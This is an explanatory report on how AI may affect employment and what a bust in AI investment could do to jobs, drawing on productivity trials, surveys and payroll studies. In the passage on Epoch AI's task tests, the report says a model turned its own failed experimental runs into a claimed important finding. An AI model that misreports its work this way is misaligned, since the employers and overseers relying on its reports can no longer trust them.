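AI's effect on jobs depends partly on how much more of a service people would buy if it were cheaper. Many small businesses would probably like software or legal advice that they can't afford today. Cheaper claims processing would create few extra car insurance claims, because it would hardly affect how many accidents people have. Programmers could therefore fare better than claims clerks even if AI does the same share of both groups' tasks.

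Bessen's model assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them completely, which he considers the usual case historically. The results change if AI can fill whole positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates firms that can hire either people or AI workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, at which Bessen's formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. Of every 22 jobs lost in that case, 13 were due to reduced hiring and nine to layoffs. With an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points. AI did about a third of the work in both cases, so the total amount of work would have to grow by about half for people to have as much to do as before. These numbers depend on the simulation's settings, but they show why an elasticity above 1 may not be enough to protect workers.

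The formula also leaves out time. A firm can dismiss people within weeks, while lower prices may take years to bring in new customers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most theory compares the economy before a change with the economy after it has adjusted. This comparison omits the months in which people look for work, lack the skills employers want or wait for wages to adjust.

Results for one firm can't simply be added up for the whole economy either. A firm may expand by taking customers from a rival, whose workers then lose their jobs. But customers may also spend what they save on something else. When the elasticity is 0.5, they spend about 11% less on the firm's product, which is enough to pay 11 workers elsewhere at the same wage. Total employment doesn't have to fall, though the 11 people who lost their jobs may not get the new jobs. The journal version of this work,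 *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may force workers into disruptive moves to new industries.

Where people live affects how hard those moves are. Brookings cites research in which states that suffered an economic shock never returned to their earlier employment path. It also finds some reassurance: the clerical jobs most exposed to AI exist nearly everywhere, so people who lose them may find other work nearby.

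### How a crash costs jobs

A crash can put people out of work even if AI never does any of their tasks. Companies stop building data centres, households that own shares spend less, and lenders who have lost money lend less.

The fall in investment would hurt American workers less than its size suggests. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre spending has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. He assumes that about three-quarters of this goes on imports, mostly computers, so if the orders stopped, much of the lost work would be in foreign factories. Imports make up only about 10% of construction costs, so electricians and builders would be among the first Americans to lose work. Circular financing would add to the damage, because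 a chipmaker that owns part of an AI company would lose both a customer and the value of its stake.

Furman estimated the boom's effects with a model that the Federal Reserve uses. He found that the spending and the rise in share prices together had lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would be painful but not a recession. However, the model treats a bust as little more than a boom in reverse, and Furman asks whether that is right. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn also finds that the fall in spending alone would probably not shrink the economy, but he warns that a disorderly crash would create uncertainty, which would reduce demand further.

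The effect on household spending is more controversial. When shares lose value, their owners feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, works through an example in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026). A 30% fall in the stock market would destroy about $24 trillion of wealth. If households cut annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $720 billion less, or a bit more than 2% of GDP. Baker says this drop, together with the end of the investment boom, would almost certainly cause a recession.

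Baker reports that Furman thinks the effect since the pandemic has been nearer one cent than three, because consumption isn't unusually high even though shares have risen so much. At one cent, the same crash would reduce spending by $240 billion. Baker replies that many people may think of mortgage payments, property tax and insurance as spending, although these aren't directly included in the official consumption figures. If so, the boom may have raised household spending by more than those figures show.

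Other estimates slightly favour Baker. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) cites research by Federal Reserve economists that put the effect at about 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. The economists attribute the decline to the growing concentration of wealth, because rich people cut their spending less when they lose a dollar. But Americans now have more stock wealth to lose. According to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), the US stock market was worth 226% of annual output, against 132% in 2001. This may be why Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, find that spending has become more responsive to share prices over time. The two Atlanta Fed economists project large falls in consumption if shares lose 25% to 50% of their value.

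The people who lose money in a crash would often be different from those who lose their jobs. The richest 10% of households own about 88% of stocks and mutual funds, according to *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026). If these households put off a holiday or a new kitchen, hotel workers and carpenters who own no shares could lose their jobs.

Loan losses can spread the damage further than shareholder losses, which mostly stop with the shareholder, apart from the wealth effect. A lender who loses money may refuse new loans to a restaurant chain or a factory that has nothing to do with AI, and those businesses then cut staff. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), expected a bust to hurt shareholders without causing a financial crisis, because cash-rich companies were paying for the boom without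 debt (BusinessWorld, *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*). This argument has since weakened. By September 2026, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) described a boom that relied increasingly on debt.

### A useful data centre that can't repay its loan

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. It pays $2 billion itself and borrows the other $8 billion at 8% interest, all due in five years. Once customers arrive, they bring in $2.5 billion a year after running costs, and the company puts all of it towards the loan at the end of each year.

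If the customers arrive at once, the company repays the debt in the fourth year. If they arrive two years late, unpaid interest raises the debt to $9.3 billion before the company has earned anything. Three years of revenue then reduce it to about $3.6 billion, which the company can't repay when the loan falls due. It couldn't repay the loan even at zero interest, because three years of revenue total only $7.5 billion.

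The data centre does the same work for the same customers in both cases. A patient lender could wait two more years for revenue to clear the debt. But even if the chips lasted five or six years, Scherer's upper figure, the company would have to replace them before it had paid for them. A real lender would probably also want interest during the first two years, so the company could default well before the loan fell due.

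Low prices can cause the same problem without any delay. If competition halved the revenue to $1.25 billion a year, the company would be about $4.4 billion short after five years, even if its data centre were full from the first day. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that stronger competition could lower the profits investors expect and cause a sudden market correction, even if AI delivers the productivity gains. Something similar may have happened in China. Baker (2026) points out in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that an index of AI and technology shares there fell by 40% while Chinese AI was gaining world market share.

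### Four possible outcomes

AI may replace much labour or little, and the investment may pay or fail. That makes four combinations, with quite different consequences for workers.

| | The investment pays | The investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| **AI replaces much labour** | Displaced workers look for jobs in a growing economy. Owners gain most, and average pay may fall. The government has larger profits to tax. | Some workers lose their jobs to AI and others to the slump. Both groups look for work while few employers are hiring, and there is less profit to tax. |
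| **AI replaces little labour** | AI mostly helps people with their work. Most keep their jobs, and pay can rise. | A recession of a familiar kind. Most of the lost jobs can return when spending recovers, because employers still need people for the tasks. |

These outcomes are not equally likely, since software that replaces many workers should also earn more. But it may not if revenue arrives late or competition is fierce, as the data centre example shows. In a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Jared Bernstein, President Biden's former chief economist, calls AI "probably a bubble" but also expects it to raise productivity significantly, perhaps even transformationally. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects on jobs and productivity, so it is not yet clear from the data which outcome is coming.

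The cheap chips that Doctorow expects a crash to leave behind could speed up displacement. If the company in the example defaults, a new owner might buy its data centre for $4 billion and make money at prices that would have ruined the old one. In the task model, cheaper AI means that software costs less than a person for more tasks. Weak demand could also add to displacement. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, firms that could grow put AI into new positions, while firms that couldn't grow used it to replace existing workers. The simulation varied how customers respond to price and did not include a recession, but a recession also limits firms' growth.

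A crash would also slow displacement in some ways. AI companies would have less money to train better models, their customers would have less to spend on adopting them, and unemployed people might accept lower pay, which would reduce the savings from using software instead. For a year or two, these forces could well outweigh those that speed displacement up. But they would do little to protect a clerk whose work software already does for a few dollars, and that clerk's job might not return when the economy recovers.

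## Experiments and surveys on AI and productivity

The risks of mass job displacement and of an AI investment bubble both depend on how much labour AI saves. Employers can't do without large numbers of workers for long unless software takes over a good part of their work, and the argument that investors have overpaid is strongest if customers find that AI saves them little labour. Savings close to zero would therefore make lasting mass displacement unlikely and a crash hard to avoid. Large savings would not settle either question, since employment also depends on demand, and repaying loans depends on when revenue arrives.

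### Trials with programmers

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers of open-source software, which anyone can read and help to write. They completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

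The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet Dubach (2026) notes on a personal blog that they believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown, which Scherer cites, applies to people who knew their code very well. The mistaken belief matters more today, because many surveys ask workers to estimate how much time they save.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The results below come from *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI, and the confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

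| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new people, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't show that AI saved time. But METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

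This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure 10%.

METR had also cut the trial's pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. Some participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

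METR's latest trial, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an AI model to a particular use. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result covers only one task, which suits AI well because anyone can immediately measure whether a script runs faster. It also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. Still, a gain of that size from changing models is a good reason not to rely on trials from 2025.

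METR also studied a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

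The estimate is fragile because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also measures how fast the models improve, which is weak evidence of how many researchers Anthropic needs. A company competing with rivals may well use the extra speed to do more research with the same staff.

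### Can AI do the work alone?

METR's trials tested people working with AI, but an employer who wants to replace someone also needs to know what AI can do alone. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round published in October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

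*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported results for newer models, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Still, none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

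A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can replace 82% of the staff, because models may earn their points on the easier requirements, as Hong and colleagues point out about the October scores. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Catching that mistake would require a checker with much of the skill that the employer hoped to stop paying for.

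A failed task can still save labour. If a research report takes an employee ten hours to write, and an AI draft takes three hours to check and repair, the employer would save seven hours even though Epoch would record a failure. The test also leaves out some of what AI already does well. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

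Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't represent office work in general. But they are better evidence of whether AI can replace workers than most benchmarks, because Epoch's staff do this work regularly and know what an acceptable result looks like. The results suggest that in late 2026 an employer could use AI to get the same work from fewer skilled people, but would still need some of them.

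### How much time workers say they save

Surveys of the whole workforce give much smaller numbers. The economist Alexander Bick and co-authors have surveyed American workers on their use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Meng and Chen (2026) use the responses in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* to examine how much job loss the employment statistics could have missed. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed adults aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours.

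In a 40-hour week, the average worker would use AI for between an hour and a half and two and a half hours and save about 34 to 53 minutes. Each hour spent with AI therefore saves roughly 21 minutes, so work that would have taken 81 minutes takes 60. Output per hour rises by about 35%, a little above the 15–30% that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report for field experiments. The average gain across the workforce is small mainly because people still do about 94% of their work without AI.

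These are workers' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's 2025 study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The surveys may also miss AI that runs without an employee, such as a system that answers customers by itself, and this kind of use is the most likely to eliminate jobs. Saved time does not automatically benefit the employer either. Workers may use it to improve their work, do more of it or take a longer break.

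### What firms report and what they spend

Scherer argues that most companies' returns show no gain from AI. The most widely repeated version of this claim, that 95% of organisations get no return, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the MIT group Project NANDA. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

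The method doesn't support the claim. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into lasting, productive use. Most of the other 95% had therefore never run a pilot, and about a quarter of the organisations that ran one had succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed one.

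Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had no effect on either their employment or their productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

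This result disappoints anyone who expected quick returns, but it is less negative than it seems. An executive may not notice that staff are saving 2% of their hours, particularly if sales rose or fell by 10% for other reasons. The three years also include a long period when the models were much weaker and few employees used them.

Payment records don't depend on executives' impressions. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, to track what firms paid to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr and to OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, bought none three years later. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, AI spending rose by only $0.03 for each $1 drop in freelance spending. In the next most reliant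 group, it rose by $0.30.

Stevens interprets the $0.03 as a 20- to 25-fold cost saving, which is too generous. The changes in spending that Stevens reports for the same firms imply about $0.05, and the records can't show whether the firms still got the same work done. A firm that had hired freelancers for one large project in 2022 would have spent less later anyway. If an employee now does the work with a chatbot, the comparison also leaves out the cost of that employee's time.

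Even so, if AI replaces a dollar of freelance work for between three and 30 cents, workers can lose a lot of income while AI companies gain little revenue. These prices are far below the 80% of a salary in the bank calculation that Doctorow mocks, though freelance writing and design differ from radiology.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War, so it doesn't look like a productivity boom. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

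Bick's surveys suggest why. Even if employers had turned every saved minute into extra output, a 2.2% saving built up since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have added only about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI, so the national figure is compatible with a modest effect from AI or with none.

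Acemoglu, whose approach Meng and Chen describe, calculates AI's gain to the whole economy from the share of tasks it affects and how much it saves on them. Large savings on a small share of tasks produce only a small overall gain. For example, if an occupation produces 2% of national output and AI lets it produce 30% more, national output gets a one-time increase of about 0.6%.

Gains also shrink within a single occupation. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared programmers who used AI tools with others who didn't. *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 MIT Sloan article about the study, reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but those using it started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. They also published more apps in popular app stores, without a matching increase in downloads or reviews.

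The main reason is that people still have to do the later stages of the work. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of producing software. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If coding takes a share *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With *p* at 30%, doubling coding speed raises total output by only 18%. If the 180% increase in activity means that coding became 2.8 times faster, the formula gives a gain of 19% to 29% across Dubach's range, close to the 30% rise in releases. The match may be partly luck, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, but it shows that a large gain on one task can occur alongside a modest gain in the finished product.

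By the same formula, output would rise by 43% if AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, and would almost triple if AI also halved the time the other stages take. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks. Across the whole workforce, if people used AI for 20% of their work hours and each of those hours saved 30 minutes, the total time saving would be 10%, several times what workers report now. Savings on that scale would make it much easier for AI companies to repay their lenders and for employers to manage with fewer people.

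## Payroll and employer records on young workers

Workers report that AI saves them about 2% of their hours, which is too little to eliminate many jobs across the economy. It could still seriously harm one group of workers if AI is well suited to most of their work. Employers' records can help identify such a group because they cover millions of people and don't depend on anyone's impression of AI. They show people in their early twenties falling behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, but it is much harder to establish whether AI is the reason.

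### The Canaries study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study by Stanford economists. It suggested that young workers may feel AI's effects before anyone else. The results below come from the study's August 2026 revision.

Their data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The economists follow only the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in total in any month. This restriction prevents new ADP customers from being counted as job growth, but it also leaves out start-ups. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of the country as a whole.

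The exposure scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, who had GPT-4 judge the tasks in each occupation. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the saving needs extra software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths, which contain very different numbers of people. The most exposed fifth of occupations had 38% of the sample's workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the Brynjolfsson study's main figures every month.

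The revised study reports six findings:

1. There is no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
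3. The gap has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025.
4. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers' departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.
5. The declines are in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has changed much less than employment, though the figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

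The study's best evidence about cause is the contrast between using AI to automate tasks and using it to help with them. This comparison relies on Anthropic's records of Claude use, which separate tasks that users hand over from tasks they work on with the model. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard-deviation increase in automating use (a typical difference between occupations). The association weakened steadily with age. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, but the jobs whose tasks people hand over to Claude may also be simpler office jobs that employers are cutting for other reasons.

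### Where the 19% comes from

Suppose that 1,000 young people worked in exposed jobs in November 2022 and another 1,000 in less exposed jobs. By June 2026, the exposed group had shrunk by about 11%, to 890, while the other had grown by about 10%, to 1,100. The exposed group therefore has 210, or 19%, fewer workers than the 1,100 it would have had if it had grown as fast as the other.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other jobs, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Some people may also count twice. If 50 graduates who would have become bookkeepers become home health aides instead, exposed employment falls by 50 and less exposed employment rises by 50, which widens the gap by 100 although nobody is out of work.

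Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

The gap is also compatible with healthy total employment. About 7% of the workers in Stanford's monthly sample were aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A shortfall of 210 for every 1,000 young workers in those occupations equals roughly 0.9% of all workers in the sample.

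The 19% decline isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the study, which came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting a whole firm at once. Those versions used data to July and September 2025, respectively. The 19% is the plain comparison above. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next eleven months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the plain comparison because it requires no modelling choices. But the model's results had also become less stable. The economists had improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and filled in some missing job codes. When they applied the original rules for choosing firms to the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was 5.3 log points (roughly 5%), compared with 11.7 in the first release, and was no longer statistically clear.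 The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth was slightly larger than before, at 12.8 log points compared with 10.5.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that the revision raises fair questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The new headline result is easier to check, but it can also mislead more easily. If firms with many young office workers had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, the plain comparison would include those effects.

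### How well the gap survives other explanations

The economists test several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms in ADP's records since 2018. The intervals are approximate 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

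| What the comparison takes into account | Gap in percentage points | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates could explain the gap, because they began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

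Remote work could also discourage firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. The study finds the same gap in jobs that people can't do from home, including jobs exposed to AI such as bank tellers and receptionists. However, when Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler accounted for remote work in data from online career profiles and job advertisements, the link with AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, and the link with AI grew stronger. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from differences in the data, and neither source represents the whole labour market.

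The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom explains little of the estimate. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes it, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

Education is the most serious challenge, since adjusting for it roughly halves the gap. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If something else has harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, a comparison that ignores education will make that harm look like an effect of AI. But AI may be best at the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

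The more detailed results are mixed. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the jobs most exposed to AI shrank while the least exposed grew, which poor schooling of graduates can't explain. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell, with little difference by exposure. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although their work is much less exposed to AI.

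The trend also began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, probably because office work suffered less in the pandemic. It then fell by about 30 points, undoing the pandemic gain by November 2022. The economists argue that a return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

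That reply is reasonable, but these figures don't show a turning point at ChatGPT's release, because relative employment fell at about five points a year both before and after it. A second cause may have replaced the first just as it ended, or one slower change may have caused the decline throughout.

National survey data show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large household survey, and the latter is within the margin of error of zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs. Some of the difference reflects a change in how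 the Census Bureau weights the survey. The gap therefore looks real in the white-collar industries, but these data don't support applying the 19% to young Americans in general.

### Government records and earlier recessions

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that match workers to employers, so its coverage doesn't depend on which firms buy ADP's services. However, the records identify workers' industry but not their occupation, which means a bank's tellers and security guards get the same exposure score.

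Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industry and state groups fell by about 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release (Meng and Chen quote 12.4%). Employment in less exposed industries was stable. Most of the decline came from a sudden and lasting drop in hiring. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it explains the speed of the drop in hiring. Comparisons with older workers suggest that some of the trends shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

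The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate means fewer hires when employers have fewer young workers. If an employer with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40%. If it later has only 80 and hires 32, the rate is again 40%, but eight fewer people get a job each year.

Meng and Chen use the same government records to test whether anything like this happened before language models existed. They sort industries by today's exposure scores and examine the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The table gives their estimates for the 21 states with records for all three periods, converted from logarithms to percentages. The relative decline in the last row is how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind, after allowing for changes among older workers in those industries.

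| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline of young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

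The relative decline was about as large in both earlier periods, when AI couldn't have caused it. These industries evidently cut back on young workers when business is bad, so the pattern alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

Unlike in the earlier periods, there has been no recession this time. Exposed industries also lost older workers in those periods, whereas recently their employment of older workers held steady or rose slightly. Meng and Chen also compared the recent decline with 30 three-year periods outside the 2008–09 recession and found it well outside the usual range. But it did not look unusual when they shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector. The decline may therefore have occurred across whole sectors, such as finance or professional services, rather than specifically in the industries within them that AI could affect most.

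### Do the firms that use AI hire fewer beginners?

If AI is the cause of the decline in junior jobs, firms that use it should have cut those jobs more than firms that don't. An American study finds that they did, but a Danish study does not.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined LinkedIn résumés with almost 200 million job advertisements, covering about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

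Junior employment followed similar paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no break in its trend. The adopters had mainly slowed their hiring, and the juniors they already employed became less likely to leave. The adopters also began to drop tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs, but not senior jobs.

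Adopters are about five times as large as other firms on average, and half of them are in information or professional services. To account for these differences, Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared junior with senior jobs inside the same firm and allowed for separate trends in each industry, and again found a decline of about 9%. This rules out a bad year that hit a whole firm equally, but not the possibility that firms already planning to manage with fewer juniors were more likely to advertise for an AI specialist.

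The timing is also odd, because the decline began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm could have rebuilt its work around the technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though the researchers can't test this directly. It is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them two years later. The explanation resembles Doctorow's claim that managers act on what they believe about AI. If the firms expected too much of AI, the decline may prove temporary.

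Denmark has better records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official data on pay, hours and jobs. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones. By late 2024, most employers in these occupations had taken some step to introduce chatbots. Where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, provided them and trained staff, 93% of workers had tried them and 28% used them daily.

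Young people's employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut young people's jobs more than workplaces that didn't, and their hiring and dismissals did not differ. Workers who used chatbots already earned more than comparable workers before the technology arrived, and their pay and hours changed no differently afterwards. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study rules out average effects above 2%. The method could detect other changes, since it showed that chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations.

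This is the best evidence against AI as the main cause, but it leaves a gap that economists call the missing intercept. Suppose every law firm takes on fewer trainees, some because software does the work and others because they expect to buy the software next year. A comparison of users and non-users will then find no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that AI can't have affected non-users much through competition, because it had not changed employment even at the firms that used it. They accept that their method would understate AI's effect if firms cut jobs in anticipation, as the American study suggests they may have.

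The two studies also differ in what they measure: one looks at employers that encourage staff to use a chatbot, and the other at employers that hire someone to build AI into the business, which is a much bigger step. Both datasets end by early 2025, before today's AI agents were available.

### What the comparisons can show about cause

Employers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so every result here depends on a comparison that other factors could distort. Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI can capture its effect on firms that only expect to use it, but it also captures anything else that affects office work. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not removes much of that distortion, but it misses any change common to both groups. Neither approach measures how many jobs were lost nationally. Even if adopters hire fewer junior workers because of AI, their competitors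 may hire some of the people they turn away.

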